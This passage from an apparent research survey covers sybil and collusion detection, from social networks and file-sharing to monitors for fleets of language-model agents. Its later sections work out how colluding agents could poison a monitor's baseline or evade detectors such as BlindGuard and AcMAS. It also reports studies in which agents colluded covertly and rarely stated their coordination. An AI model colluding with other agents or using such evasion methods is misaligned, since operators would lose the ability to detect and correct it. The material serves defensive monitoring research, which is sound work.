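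These links took little money or effort to get. Commercial software, which cost $37 in one case, automatically sent friend requests to popular users. In a sample of 1,000 fakes and 1,000 normal users, people accepted 26% of the fakes' requests, compared with 79% of normal users'. At a 26% acceptance rate, a fake needs about 600 requests to get 155 friends. Renren required anyone who sent 50 requests in a day to solve a puzzle, but a fake could stay just below that limit and still get 155 friends in under two weeks. Most links between fakes seem to have been accidental. A fake with many friends looked popular, so other fakes' software sometimes picked it as a target, and 80% of fakes accepted every request they received.

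The Renren and Tuenti results differ partly because the teams found their fakes in different ways. The Tuenti team looked at the bottom of SybilRank's list, where the algorithm is designed to place poorly connected accounts. About 15% of the Renren sample came from a detector that looks for accounts whose friends don't know one another, so it tends to find fakes outside clusters. The other 85% came from spam filters, address tracking, user complaints and similar methods. Tuenti was also invitation-only, so every fake there began with a link to whoever had invited it.

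Renren had more success using honest users' responses to friend requests from fakes. A simple rule flagged accounts that sent more than 20 requests in a set period, had fewer than half of them accepted, and had friends who rarely knew one another. On the sample of 2,000 accounts, it caught 98.7% of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of normal users. Using a version of this detector, Renren banned nearly 100,000 accounts in about six months. Facebook's SybilEdge also uses people's responses to requests. According to *Friend or Faux* (2020), it ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real user over 90% of the time, even among new accounts that had sent few requests.

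In *SoK*, a survey of these defences, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues simulated the Renren attack on a network of 63,392 Facebook accounts. They measured how often each method ranked a random honest account as more trustworthy than a random fake, where guessing would score 0.5. SybilLimit scored 0.45, SybilGuard 0.44 and Gatekeeper 0.49, while two methods based on community detection scored 0.34 and 0.37.

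They recommend adding simple behavioural checks, which could push attackers back into the clusters that trust-based methods can find. One such check, flagging accounts whose friend requests are often rejected, helps much less when honest users carelessly accept requests from fakes. Suppose the operator flags any account with an acceptance rate below 50%, and honest users accept 10% of a fake's requests. A fake that sends 100 requests to honest users gains 10 friends, and needs another 80 requests accepted by other fakes to reach 50%. It then has eight links to fakes for every link to an honest user. At Renren's acceptance rate of 26%, the fake gains 26 honest friends and needs only 48 accepted requests from other fakes, which is fewer than two for every link to an honest user.

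### Honest users form communities too

Trust-based methods can also fail when attack links are scarce, if honest users have few links to one another. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two related methods on a network of two communities with 256 accounts each. All four ranked the trusted account's own community highest but agreed on very little else. In effect, each was detecting the community around the trusted account, and an ordinary community-detection algorithm did about as well.

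The team then took 512 honest accounts and rewired their links step by step into two communities, keeping the total number of links the same. At each step they attached 256 fakes through 40 random attack links. By the end, only five links joined the two honest communities, so each had more links to the fakes than to the other community, and all four methods were barely more accurate than guessing. Across eight real networks, the methods were also less accurate when the network was more strongly divided into communities (correlation −0.81). In a network of Rice University graduate students, an attacker who could place links near the trusted account got its fakes ranked above honest users.

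SybilLimit's data preparation hides some of this problem by repeatedly removing every account with fewer than five links, which makes the remaining network mix faster. In a network of Wikipedia editors, Alvisi and colleagues found that this step removed over 85% of the members, who then counted as fakes.

Putting a seed in every community, as at Tuenti, is a practical remedy. Alvisi and colleagues call the results encouraging but warn that success isn't guaranteed, because a seed near the fakes can send them a lot of trust. They conclude that a defence should certify a region around an honest account instead of trying to classify the whole network. Their preferred method scores accounts with random walks that return to the seed with a fixed probability at each step, then divides each score by the account's number of links. Suppose a region has 1,000 accounts, and the position of a walk inside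 it is nearly independent of its starting point after about 10 steps. If far fewer than 1,000/10 = 100 links lead out of the region, nearly all of the 1,000 top-ranked accounts will belong to it for most choices of seed inside it.

This smaller goal suits a peer monitor quite well. The monitor needs a clean sample of agents that do the same job as a baseline for comparing the others in that job. Honest agents outside the vouched region lose their influence on the baseline, but the monitor does not have to treat them as fake. The operator would still need a seed for each kind of job, since support agents and coding agents may have as little to do with each other as two separate student communities.

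### Mass registration on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, accounts far outnumbered the people behind them. In early February 2026 the site listed more than 1.6 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, Fortune (2026) reported. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, Wiz put the ratio at 88 agents per owner, based on an earlier count of 1.5 million agents. Wiz added that the site did not limit how fast agents could be registered, so anyone could register millions with a simple loop. The site also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, according to another report by Fortune (2026).

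The average was 88 agents per owner, but a few owners may have held most of the agents, and running many agents is not evidence of coordination. Against 1.5 million other agents, an attacker would need about 103,000 accounts to hide from an alarm based on the mean and standard deviation, or about 476,000 to hide from one based on the median. A script could register either number in a loop. If the baseline counted each owner once, the attacker would instead need about 1,160 or 5,400 owner accounts. This would be much better protection only if owner accounts were hard to fake, and Wiz's co-founder said that Moltbook did not verify identity.

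### What could serve as a costly link between agents

Yu and colleagues designed SybilLimit for links that record real-world trust between people. They considered these links much stronger than links based on past transactions. Friend links on Renren turned out to be too easy to form to indicate that kind of trust. For AI agents, an operator has to find a relationship that an honest party would not enter into with just anyone.

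Messages are a poor basis for trust links between agents. Among people, they are fairly good evidence of a real relationship, and Viswanath and colleagues suggested using them to weed out weak friendships, because even users who befriend everybody talk to only a few. But many agents are built to answer anyone who writes to them, so a single fake can message 1,000 honest agents, get 1,000 replies, and have 1,000 attack links within minutes.

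Delegation is stronger evidence of trust when an agent hands over data or credentials with the task, because it stands to lose something if the recipient misbehaves. Trust should then flow only from the delegating agent to the recipient, since a fake can delegate as many tasks as it likes to honest agents. SybilRank treats every link as running both ways, so it would need to be changed. Similarly, only payments from honest agents should count, because fakes can pay one another in a circle and lose only the transaction fees. An attacker can still earn both kinds of link by doing good work at low prices for a while, but this takes some resources.

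Two agents with the same operator or code are alike, but one doesn't necessarily trust the other. If trust spread between agents with the same code, an attacker could copy a popular open-source agent and gain a link to every honest agent running the same code. Shared operators and shared code are more useful for deciding which agents to count as one before spreading trust.

Human vouching comes closest to the links that SybilLimit assumed. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) proposes a publishing network that makes identities hard to obtain by requiring members to put a stake behind the newcomers they vouch for and newcomers to serve a probation period. Prost has tested the design only on synthetic data and has not implemented the system. An attacker may also need to fool or bribe only a few people. If each of them let in ten fakes,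 then in a population with 1,000 honest agents the attacker would need 32 such people to hide from the median-based alarm, and only 7 to hide from the one based on the mean and standard deviation.

Even links that are hard to form offer little protection once an attacker takes over an honest agent, because the attacker gains all its links without persuading anyone to trust a new account. Moltbook's database exposed the access keys of 1.5 million agents, which would have let an outsider take them over. SybilLimit counts a compromised account as a fake, so each of its links to an honest account becomes an attack link. In the earlier example of a planted document that corrupts 300 agents, the attacker gains 6,000 attack links if each agent has 20 honest neighbours.

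## Field tests of finding colluders by their excessive similarity

Methods based on trust links miss attackers who hijack honest accounts or make real friends. But those accounts still have to act together to achieve much, and a monitor can look for that coordination. This approach flags groups whose members agree with one another more than independent actors would, rather than agents that differ from their peers.

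Facebook found more than two million malicious accounts by their excessive similarity in one month of 2013, and over 99% of the flagged accounts its staff checked were malicious. The method works on people because their behaviour is normally diverse. But copies of one AI model often act alike without colluding, and a monitor that doesn't account for this can raise thousands of false alarms.

### Why a moving norm leaves a trace

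Suppose a fleet has n agents and agent i changes its behaviour by dᵢ. The fleet's average then changes by D = (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n, and

D² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢdⱼ.

The right-hand side is the average product of two agents' changes over all pairs. If agents change independently, the positive and negative products largely cancel, and the agents' average hardly moves. To move it far, an attacker needs many pairs of agents that change in the same direction, and the monitor looks for such pairs. An attacker who only wants to widen the spread can send half its agents up and half down, but the agents within each half still change alike.

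To decide how much agreement is too much, the monitor needs a null model of how often independent actors would agree. If two independent agents each delete files in 5% of hours, both will do so in 0.25% of hours, or about 2.5 hours out of 1,000, so 30 shared hours would need an explanation.

A good null model also allows for popularity, since millions of people follow the same celebrity without coordinating. *Inferring Strange Behavior from Connectivity Pattern in Social Networks* uses a random network in which some accounts are far more popular than others but no group acts in lockstep. The random network contains no large, dense blocks of links, but on the Chinese network Weibo, 83,208 accounts made 81.3% of all possible links to the same group of accounts. *Catching Synchronized Behaviors in Large Networks* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2016) looks for similar traces of bought Twitter followers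 and networks of hijacked computers.

### CopyCatch: the same Pages at the same times

Sellers of fake Facebook Likes need many accounts to raise a Page's Like count, and because accounts are hard to obtain, they use the same ones for many customers. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) classifies a group as suspicious if at least n users Liked the same m Pages, and the group's Likes for each Page fell within a set period, such as a week. Each Page has its own period, so promoting one Page in January and the next in July doesn't help an attacker evade detection. A looser version also counts users who match on most of the Pages.

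Finding every such group exactly would take far too much computation, so CopyCatch searches outward from random starting points:

1. Pick a random Like and find other users who Liked that Page at around the same time.
2. Find the m Pages that most of these users Liked at around the same times as one another.
3. Centre each Page's period on the average time of the group's Likes.
4. Find all users who match on enough of these Pages, then repeat from step 2.

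Beutel and colleagues started from random Likes rather than from accounts Facebook already suspected, because assumptions about attackers could help the attackers hide.

They also calculated how much an attacker can do without forming a suspicious group. Suppose an attacker with N accounts promotes M Pages one at a time, using as many accounts on each as it safely can. The most Likes it can add quickly is

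(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1).

Facebook keeps its real settings secret, but Beutel and colleagues give n = 20, m = 5 and a period of one week as an illustration. With those settings, an attacker with 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages would get 5,824 Likes instead of 100,000. After that, the attacker could add fewer than 20 Likes a week to most Pages.

This limit applies only to that strategy, and an attacker who picks Pages at random does much better. If each account Likes a random 30% of the Pages, the attacker gets about 30,000 Likes in a week. On average, only 2.4 accounts will Like any particular set of five Pages, and the chance that 20 accounts share any set is well under one in 1,000. If the detector also counts accounts that match on four of the five Pages, the attacker has to drop to about 15%, which still produces 15,000 Likes. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that they have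 no useful upper bound on the best possible attack. Finding such a bound involves the Zarankiewicz problem of how many links a network can hold without containing a complete block of a given size, which was unsolved when they wrote.

In February 2013, an investigation of 22 randomly chosen clusters that CopyCatch had caught found that all 22 had produced Likes deceitfully. A sample that small is consistent with an error rate of up to about 13%. Most of the clusters involved real people's accounts: thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and four from other malware, stolen passwords and social engineering. Only five consisted of fake accounts.

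Nobody knew how many fake Likes CopyCatch missed on Facebook. In one run on artificial data with planted attacks, it found few of the attackers in groups of the minimum size but nearly all of those in much larger groups, and it raised no false alarms.

### SynchroTrap: pairs first, then clusters

CopyCatch assumes that a user performs each action only once. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) introduced SynchroTrap, a system that also handles repeated actions, such as logging in or uploading photos.

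SynchroTrap records who acted, when, and on what target or from which internet address. Two accounts' actions match if they share the target or address and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of accounts A and B over a week is

matched actions / (A's actions + B's actions − matched actions).

If A uploads 10 photos and B uploads 12 from the same address, and 8 match, their similarity is 8/14, or 0.57. SynchroTrap links every pair whose similarity passes a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as a cluster. It compares only accounts that share a target or an address, to limit computation.

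Facebook's security team acted only on clusters of more than about 200 accounts, because almost every account in clusters that large was malicious. The table shows the results for August 2013. Staff measured precision, the share of caught accounts that were malicious, by checking random samples.

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts caught | Precision | Also caught by other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
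| Liking Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 24% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 11% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | No earlier detector |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | No earlier detector |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 2% |

SynchroTrap therefore found many accounts that Facebook's other systems had missed, as well as accounts that SybilRank would have missed. About 40% of the accounts caught at login, and about 15% of those caught in each of the other Facebook applications, were at the very bottom of SybilRank's list, but others were in the middle or near the top. Well-connected accounts are useful for spreading spam photos, and attackers can get them by hijacking real users' accounts.

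The cutoff of 200 would be too high for a smaller fleet. In the running example, 64 colluding agents out of 1,000 can defeat an alarm based on the mean and standard deviation, and Facebook's rule would discard a cluster that small. A lower cutoff would catch it, but would probably also flag more innocent groups.

Cao and colleagues prove that only a limited number of accounts can act on one target undetected, however many the attacker owns, but the limit is too high to matter in practice. With one-hour windows and a week of data, it is the number of ways to choose 84 of the 168 hours, or about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts.

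Limited resources are more likely to hold attackers back. Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers synchronise because they have few machines and their customers want results by a deadline. Someone slowly poisoning a baseline has no customer waiting, so they are under less time pressure to synchronise.

### Camouflage and larger pools of accounts

Colluders can try to look normal by mixing their joint actions with ordinary ones, for example by following celebrities as well as paying customers. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (2017) presents FRAUDAR, an algorithm that looks for dense blocks of accounts and targets in a way that camouflage cannot easily defeat. It scores a block by the links inside it:

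score = total weight of links inside the block / number of accounts and targets in the block.

FRAUDAR gives less weight to links to very popular targets. It starts with the whole network, repeatedly removes the account or target that contributes least to the score, and returns the highest-scoring block found along the way. Following celebrities adds links outside the block, so it does not lower the block's score.

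FRAUDAR's result always scores at least half as high as the best block in the network, which limits how many links a hidden group can have. If every link has a weight of 1 and FRAUDAR returns a harmless block with a score of 10, no block can score above 20. A hidden group of 100 accounts and 100 targets can then have at most 200 × 20 = 4,000 links, or an average of 40 followers per target. The limit is looser in networks where honest users form dense blocks of their own.

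The bound also gets looser as the attacker adds accounts. With 1,000 accounts and the same 100 targets, the limit rises to 220 followers per target, although each account uses only 22 links. *FraudTrap* (2018) describes this weakness, in which fraudsters make the block less dense and harder to detect by spreading their actions over more accounts.

In a Twitter network with 1.47 billion follow links, FRAUDAR picked out a block of more than 4,000 accounts. According to *Carnegie Mellon Algorithm Uncovers Online Social Site Fraudsters* (Schaffhauser, 2016), 57% of the followers in the suspicious group looked fraudulent, compared with 12% in a control group. The difference was smaller for the accounts they followed, at 40% compared with 25%.

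### What collusion looked like in the Maze network

*An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) examined a month of activity in early 2005 on Maze, a file-sharing system run by Peking University. Maze's central server logged every transfer, which gave the team an unusually complete view of a real network. That month, 161,000 users made 32 million transfers.

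Users earned 1.5 points for each megabyte they uploaded and spent at most 1 point for each megabyte they downloaded. More points meant faster downloads and a place on a public list of generous users. Two users who sent each other 10 gigabytes would each gain at least 5,000 points, which made collusion profitable. The team built four detectors:

- **Repetition** looked for users who sent the same content to the same person again and again. One user, whom the study calls Alice, uploaded a single 3-gigabyte DVD image 29 times.
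- **Mutual uploads** looked for pairs who uploaded more to each other than to everyone else. It found 73 such pairs among 28,000 that had exchanged files.
- **Throwaway accounts** looked for users whose many downloaders ran on only a few machines.
- **Traffic concentration** looked for users who sent most of their uploads to a single machine.

Mutual collusion usually involved two people and rarely three or more. The other common pattern was a star, where one person created several accounts, used up their starting points by downloading from a main account, and abandoned the extra accounts after a day or two. Colluders usually had similar IP addresses, probably because they needed fast connections to move so much data.

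The detectors for mutual uploads and throwaway accounts had no top colluders in common. The traffic concentration detector caught most of both kinds of colluder. It flagged seven heavy uploaders, six of whom another detector had also flagged. Most of the colluders it missed sent nearly all their uploads to one machine but uploaded less than the 50 gigabytes it required. An operator would need several detectors to cover different forms of collusion, or a broad measure like concentration with a carefully chosen threshold.

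These results come from colluders who made no effort to hide. Lian and colleagues point out that changing a single bit of a file would evade the repetition detector. They also had no independent record of who was colluding, so the main evidence that any detector was right is its overlap with the others.

The study also tested EigenTrust, with ten trusted users as the seed, and several colluders got high scores. One of the trusted users, Ted, had downloaded less than a megabyte from a colluder, Larry, and this alone raised Larry's score about eightfold. Ted had looked suspicious under the repetition detector because he sent duplicate files to eight people, but he was simply the month's biggest uploader, and his downloaders had little in common.

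EigenTrust also gave a low score to Wayne, an honest user who had served 722 others. Most of those users attended his university, where students shared files mainly with one another over a fast local network and uploaded little to outsiders. EigenTrust in effect treated the whole university as a colluding group.

### When only some members collude

Competition authorities face a similar problem when firms secretly agree on who will win a contract and what the losers will bid. The agreed bids may be suspiciously close together, but honest bids from other firms can hide this. Suppose three cartel members bid 100, 101 and 102, and three honest firms bid 85, 93 and 112. The standard deviation is 9.2% of the average for all six bids, but only 1% for the cartel's three.

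*A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) therefore calculates such statistics for every subgroup of three or four bids. Each statistic's mean, median, maximum and minimum across the subgroups go into a machine-learning model, which estimates the probability of collusion. On Swiss data, this method was better than earlier ones at detecting cartels that included only some of the bidders.

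The same idea could help a monitor find a small colluding group inside a mostly honest fleet, but it faces two obstacles. Six bids contain only 20 subgroups of three, while 1,000 agents contain about 166 million, some of which will look very similar by chance. The model also has to be trained on known cases of collusion and honest bidding, and operators of AI agents have few such cases.

### Fortytwo: a penalty for mutual support among AI models

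*Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a network of language models that answer questions together. Each node, a computer running a model, answers the question and then compares pairs of other nodes' answers. The network combines these comparisons into a ranking and returns the top-ranked answer. An attacker with several nodes could have them favor one another's answers.

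For each pair of nodes, Fortytwo tracks

cᵢⱼ = (times i ranked j in the top half) / (rounds in which both took part).

If rankings were random, the expected value with N nodes would be N / (2(N − 1)), slightly more than one half because nodes do not rank themselves. Fortytwo then reduces the weight wⱼ of a suspected colluder to

wⱼ · exp(−λ · max(0, cᵢⱼ − τ)),

where τ is typically 1.2 times the expected value and λ is typically between 10 and 20. With 35 nodes, the expected value is 0.515 and τ is 0.618. If i always ranks j in the top half, a λ of 10 cuts the weight to 2% of its original value.

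This null model does not account for the quality of the answers. If node j gives good answers and honest nodes rank it in the top half 80% of the time, the same formula cuts its weight to 16%, even though nobody has colluded. A better test would compare i's support for j with the support that other nodes give j in the same rounds, because i's support is unremarkable if everyone ranks j highly.

The experiments are more informative about accuracy than about collusion. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fortytwo scored 85.90%, while majority voting among the same models scored 68.69%. Its accuracy stayed above 70% when up to 30% of nodes gave random or hostile rankings. But Larin and colleagues did not report how often the collusion penalty caught colluders or punished honest nodes, and they did not test the system without the penalty.

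They report simulations in which running several colluding nodes was never profitable when λ was above 10 and the entry tests were expensive enough. But their formula for the attacker's income multiplies it by exp(−λcᵢⱼ) for each partner, without subtracting τ. This penalises even ordinary levels of support, so the simulations may overstate how well the actual rule deters collusion.

The test network also contained copies of only three models, including 17 copies of one. Copies of a model may well prefer the same kinds of answers, and a test against the random null model would count that shared preference as collusion too.

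### Innocent similarity between copies

Wayne's university looked like a colluding group because its students shared a fast network. Copies of an AI model share much more, including their training and often their instructions and tasks. The null model therefore has to describe how often innocent agents with the same model, prompt and task would agree.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 copies of one model, each copy exports files in about 10 hours out of every 100, and a monitor is designed on the assumption that the exports happen at random times. Under that assumption, two agents should export in the same hour about once per 100 hours, and the chance that they share nine or more hours is less than one in a million. Flagging every pair that shares at least nine should then produce about 0.4 false alarms per 100 hours across the fleet's 499,500 pairs.

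In fact, the agents do five different jobs, with 200 agents in each. Each job receives work in 20 of the 100 hours, at different times from the other jobs, and each agent independently exports files in half of its job's working hours. Two agents with the same job now share five export hours on average, and about 4.1% of such pairs share nine or more. There are 99,500 same-job pairs, so the monitor raises about 4,070 alarms even though no agents are colluding. If it then clustered the flagged pairs as SynchroTrap does, it would probably put more than half of the agents in each job into a single suspicious group.

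A monitor can avoid these alarms by comparing two agents only during their job's working hours and counting the hours in which both export or neither does. Innocent pairs agree about half the time. The chance that an innocent pair agrees in all 20 hours is about one in a million, so only 0.1 such pairs are expected among 99,500, and colluders that act identically every hour still stand out.

Finding colluders by their similarity works only if innocent agents vary. If each agent exports files in 95% of its working hours, two innocent agents agree 90.5% of the time, and about 13,500 innocent pairs have identical records. Perfect agreement is then almost no evidence of collusion, so the monitor has to compare actions on which innocent copies of a model differ, such as the order of their steps or the files they choose. More predictable models have fewer such actions.

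Adjusting for too many causes of similarity can hide an attack. If every agent reads a document with planted instructions, the document fully explains why they behave alike, and a monitor that adjusts for it will not flag the similarity. An operator should therefore also inspect the inputs that explain a sudden rise in similarity.

Colluders may also distort the null model if the monitor estimates normal agreement from the fleet itself. This is harder than poisoning an ordinary baseline, because colluders can fully control agreement only between their own agents. If they make up 24% of the fleet, pairs of colluders are about 6% of all pairs. An operator could avoid the problem by running clean copies of the model on the same tasks in an isolated environment and using their rate of agreement as a fixed reference, but would have to repeat the measurement whenever the model, prompt or work changed.

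## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Researchers have recently tested monitors on groups of language-model agents, mostly groups of 3 to 80. One detector still worked well when half the group was compromised. But it started from records of clean runs, so this is weak evidence that it would work against a group that can shift the norm before it misbehaves. Detectors built to find collusion respond mostly to the instruction to collude, and can flag agents that refuse it almost as often as agents that obey it.

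### BlindGuard: judging agents against the current group

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that needs no labelled examples of attacks. In the tests, agents answer questions together over three rounds and pass messages along a chain, a tree, a star or a random network. A language encoder turns each agent's reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network then combines this vector with the average vectors for the agent's neighbours and for the whole group.

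The network trains only on clean runs. To give it something to tell apart from normal replies, the team adds noise to some of the vectors:

x̃ = x + α‖x‖u,

where x is the original vector, ‖x‖ its length, u a random direction of length 1, and α the relative size of the noise, which they set to 0.8. The network learns to place unaltered replies close together and noisy ones far from them.

When the detector is in use, agent i in a group of N gets the score

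s(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the network's output for agent i, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. BlindGuard then cuts the links of the three agents with the highest scores. The training data are clean, but the detector judges each agent against the current group, including any compromised members.

A simplified calculation shows how a large group could exploit this. Suppose a share e of the agents is compromised, any two agents on the same side have a similarity of 1, and any two on opposite sides have a lower similarity q. A compromised agent's score then exceeds an honest agent's by

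(1 − 2e)(1 − q).

The gap between honest and compromised agents shrinks as the compromised share of the population grows. It reverses when that share passes one half, or sooner if the compromised agents are tightly coordinated. For example, if two honest agents have a similarity of 0.8, two compromised agents 1, and a mixed pair 0.6, the compromised agents look more normal than the honest ones once they exceed a third of the population.

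Miao and colleagues compromised three agents in every test, which is 15% of their 20-agent groups and 6% of their 50-agent groups. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen compromised agent scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. When the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, BlindGuard's AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, depending on the attack and the network. The AUC of G-Safeguard, a detector trained on labelled attacks, ranged from 0.94 to 1.00.

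That advantage disappeared when the attack differed from the one used in training. G-Safeguard was trained on prompt injection, which plants instructions in an agent's input, and tested on agents with false information in their memories. Its AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, while BlindGuard's was between 0.73 and 0.79. This supports the main argument for anomaly detection, that it can catch attacks nobody has labelled.

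BlindGuard limited the damage even when its ranking was only moderately accurate. After three rounds in a star network, one prompt-injection attack succeeded 50% of the time without a defence and 22% with BlindGuard. BlindGuard also cut the success rate of a memory attack from 30% to 6% with 20 agents, and from 21% to 4% with 50 agents.

Miao and colleagues also ran two small tests of attackers who adapt. In one, a compromised agent behaved conspicuously to draw attention away from its partners, and BlindGuard still cut the attack's success rate in the star network from 36% to 17%. In the other, compromised agents tried to make their replies resemble normal ones, and the AUC was between 0.76 and 0.84, about the same as for the ordinary attack.

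These results slightly overstate the detector's performance, because it was given the number of agents to cut off. When it could cut off only two of the three agents, one attack in random networks succeeded 34% of the time instead of 27%. An operator would not know the number and would need a threshold. With a threshold, the detector did about as well in some networks and worse in others. For example, memory attacks in the star network succeeded 16% of the time instead of 9%.

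BlindGuard also missed malicious agents that stayed on topic and raised plausible objections, and it flagged honest agents that reasoned in an unusual style.

### AcMAS: judging agents against a stored record

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, present AcMAS, a detector that examines a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing a reply) instead of the text it writes. Because AcMAS needs access to these activations, an operator cannot use it on a closed model available only through a vendor's interface.

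AcMAS takes the activations from the model's final layer at the end of each reply and scales them to a vector h of length 1. It compares this with a reference μ, the average of such vectors from clean runs:

δ = 1 − h · μ.

It flags the agent if δ is above 0.12. About 50 clean runs are enough to build a good reference.

What happens to the reference afterwards depends on how the agents work. If they work independently, each at its own pace, AcMAS keeps μ fixed. If they work together in rounds, AcMAS updates it after each round:

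μₜ = 0.7 μₜ₋₁ + 0.3 × (average h of the agents it judged normal in the previous round).

A group of compromised agents can influence the reference only through this update. The table compares the three arrangements.

| Detector | Reference for "normal" | Group size | Compromised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard | The current group, compared by a network trained on clean runs | Up to 50 | 3 agents | AUC 0.60 to 0.94 |
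| AcMAS, agents in rounds | Clean runs, then updated from the live group | 8 to 80 | Up to 40% | F1 0.93 to 0.95 |
| AcMAS, agents working independently | Clean runs only | 8 to 80 | Up to 40% | F1 0.92 to 0.94 |

The F1 scores are high, but AcMAS flagged 4% to 7% of honest agents. At 5%, a fleet of 1,000 honest agents would produce 50 false alarms in each round of replies.

In a separate test, the F1 score stayed above 0.90 until half the agents were compromised and then fell. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to a less reliable reference. A baseline estimated only from the live group would have no protection at that point, so the clean starting record probably helped.

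It would help less in a fleet that runs for a long time. After ten updates, the clean runs make up less than 3% of the reference (0.7¹⁰), and Kloft and Laskov's ceiling for a moving average should roughly apply. Compromised agents that supply 40% of the accepted replies could then shift the reference by up to two thirds of the alarm distance, if honest agents keep behaving as before. Changing the factor of 0.7 affects only how fast the reference shifts.

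However, honest agents' activations may also shift when they read the compromised agents' messages, as Xu and colleagues describe. The reference could then drift further than the ceiling allows, as network coordinates did under frog-boiling attacks.

Xu and colleagues leave attacks that shift activations gradually to future work. They suggest updating only on replies that look benign. But AcMAS already excludes the agents it flags, and earlier researchers poisoned anomaly detectors for network traffic and industrial sensors even though those detectors also excluded data they flagged.

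A poisoned reference could also do direct harm, because AcMAS uses it to correct the agents it flags. It moves their activations part of the way towards the reference:

corrected activations = h + λ(μ − h),

where λ rises from 0 at δ = 0.12 to 1 at δ = 0.35. With a clean reference this works well. In one test, groups completed 98% of their tasks when AcMAS corrected flagged agents and 68% when it isolated them. If colluders had shifted the reference, the same correction would push honest agents towards the colluders' behaviour.

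Neither Miao and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested a group of agents that first shifts a live reference and then misbehaves. Their scores therefore measure how well the detectors find compromised agents among normal ones, but not how well they resist coordinated baseline poisoning.

### The cost of a clean reference

Keeping the reference fixed would prevent this kind of poisoning, but Xu and colleagues found that it can lower performance. When they turned off the updates for agents that worked in rounds, the F1 score on one set of questions fell from 0.95 to 0.87. With a fixed reference, the F1 score on the same questions was about 0.93 for agents that worked independently, so the effect of fixing the reference seems to depend on how a group works.

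It is much larger when the work changes. Xu and colleagues built a reference from 100 clean runs in which agents answered common-sense questions, then applied it to agents that used software tools. It flagged every honest agent. They added clean runs of the new work step by step:

| Clean runs of the new work added to the original 100 | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 100% |
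| 150 | 70% |
| 200 | 16% |
| 300 | 7% |

The old runs caused the delay because they stayed in the average. Building a new reference takes only 50 to 100 runs, so an operator who knows that the work has changed should replace the old record instead of adding to it. Someone still has to verify that the new runs are clean.

### Probes for collusion

Collusion detectors look for agents working together towards something their operator did not approve. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. The training data came from committees of four agents, two of which were instructed to steer the vote in secret. Training finds the direction in the activations that best separates colluders from honest agents, and an agent's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

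The monitor then has to turn four scores into one judgement about the group. One rule uses the highest score. Another, called Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Suppose colluders score 5 and honest agents score 1:

| Colluders among the four agents | Highest score | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 |
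| 4 | 5 | 0 |

Deception Split compares agents with one another, so it fails when all the agents collude. The highest score depends only on what the probe learned in training, so the size of the group does not affect it. But if a model update raised every honest agent's score to 5, the highest-score rule would trigger a false alarm and Deception Split would not. The running example has the same trade-off between comparing agents with their peers and comparing them with a fixed reference.

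Rose and colleagues found no rule that was best for every task. They know of no test that is always the most powerful when the number of colluders and the strength of their signal are unknown, and they doubt that one exists.

The probes were trained only on committees, but they also detected collusion in a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and passed the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The best rule for each of four models had an AUC between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples, caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs. The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents had begun to collude without being told to. In one of these settings, agents stated their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a monitor that looked for explicit agreements would have missed almost all the collusion.

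A monitor that checks a group after every round must also limit its total false alarms. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, 100 checks have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Rose and colleagues address this by combining evidence across rounds. In the simplest version, the monitor calculates after each round how many times more likely the latest scores are if the agents are colluding than if they are honest. It multiplies these ratios together and raises an alarm when the product reaches 100. For honest agents, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the monitor runs. If colluders produce a ratio of 3 each round, the alarm goes off in round five.

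This guarantee depends on an accurate description of honest behaviour. Suppose a harmless update makes honest agents' scores look 1.1 times as likely under collusion as under honest behaviour in every round. The product of these ratios then passes 100 after 49 rounds, and the monitor flags an honest group as colluding.

### Honest agents that look like colluders

In earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction rather than collusion itself. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) checked for this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding honest agents that resemble colluders in various ways.

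The experiments included 2,500 committee discussions with three to eight agents each, and 1,476 discussions about whether to accept a change to a computer program. Anywhere from one agent to all but one could be colluding. Some honest agents used a private channel for legitimate coordination, and others openly preferred the colluders' option. The most informative group received the same instruction to collude as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided to refuse.

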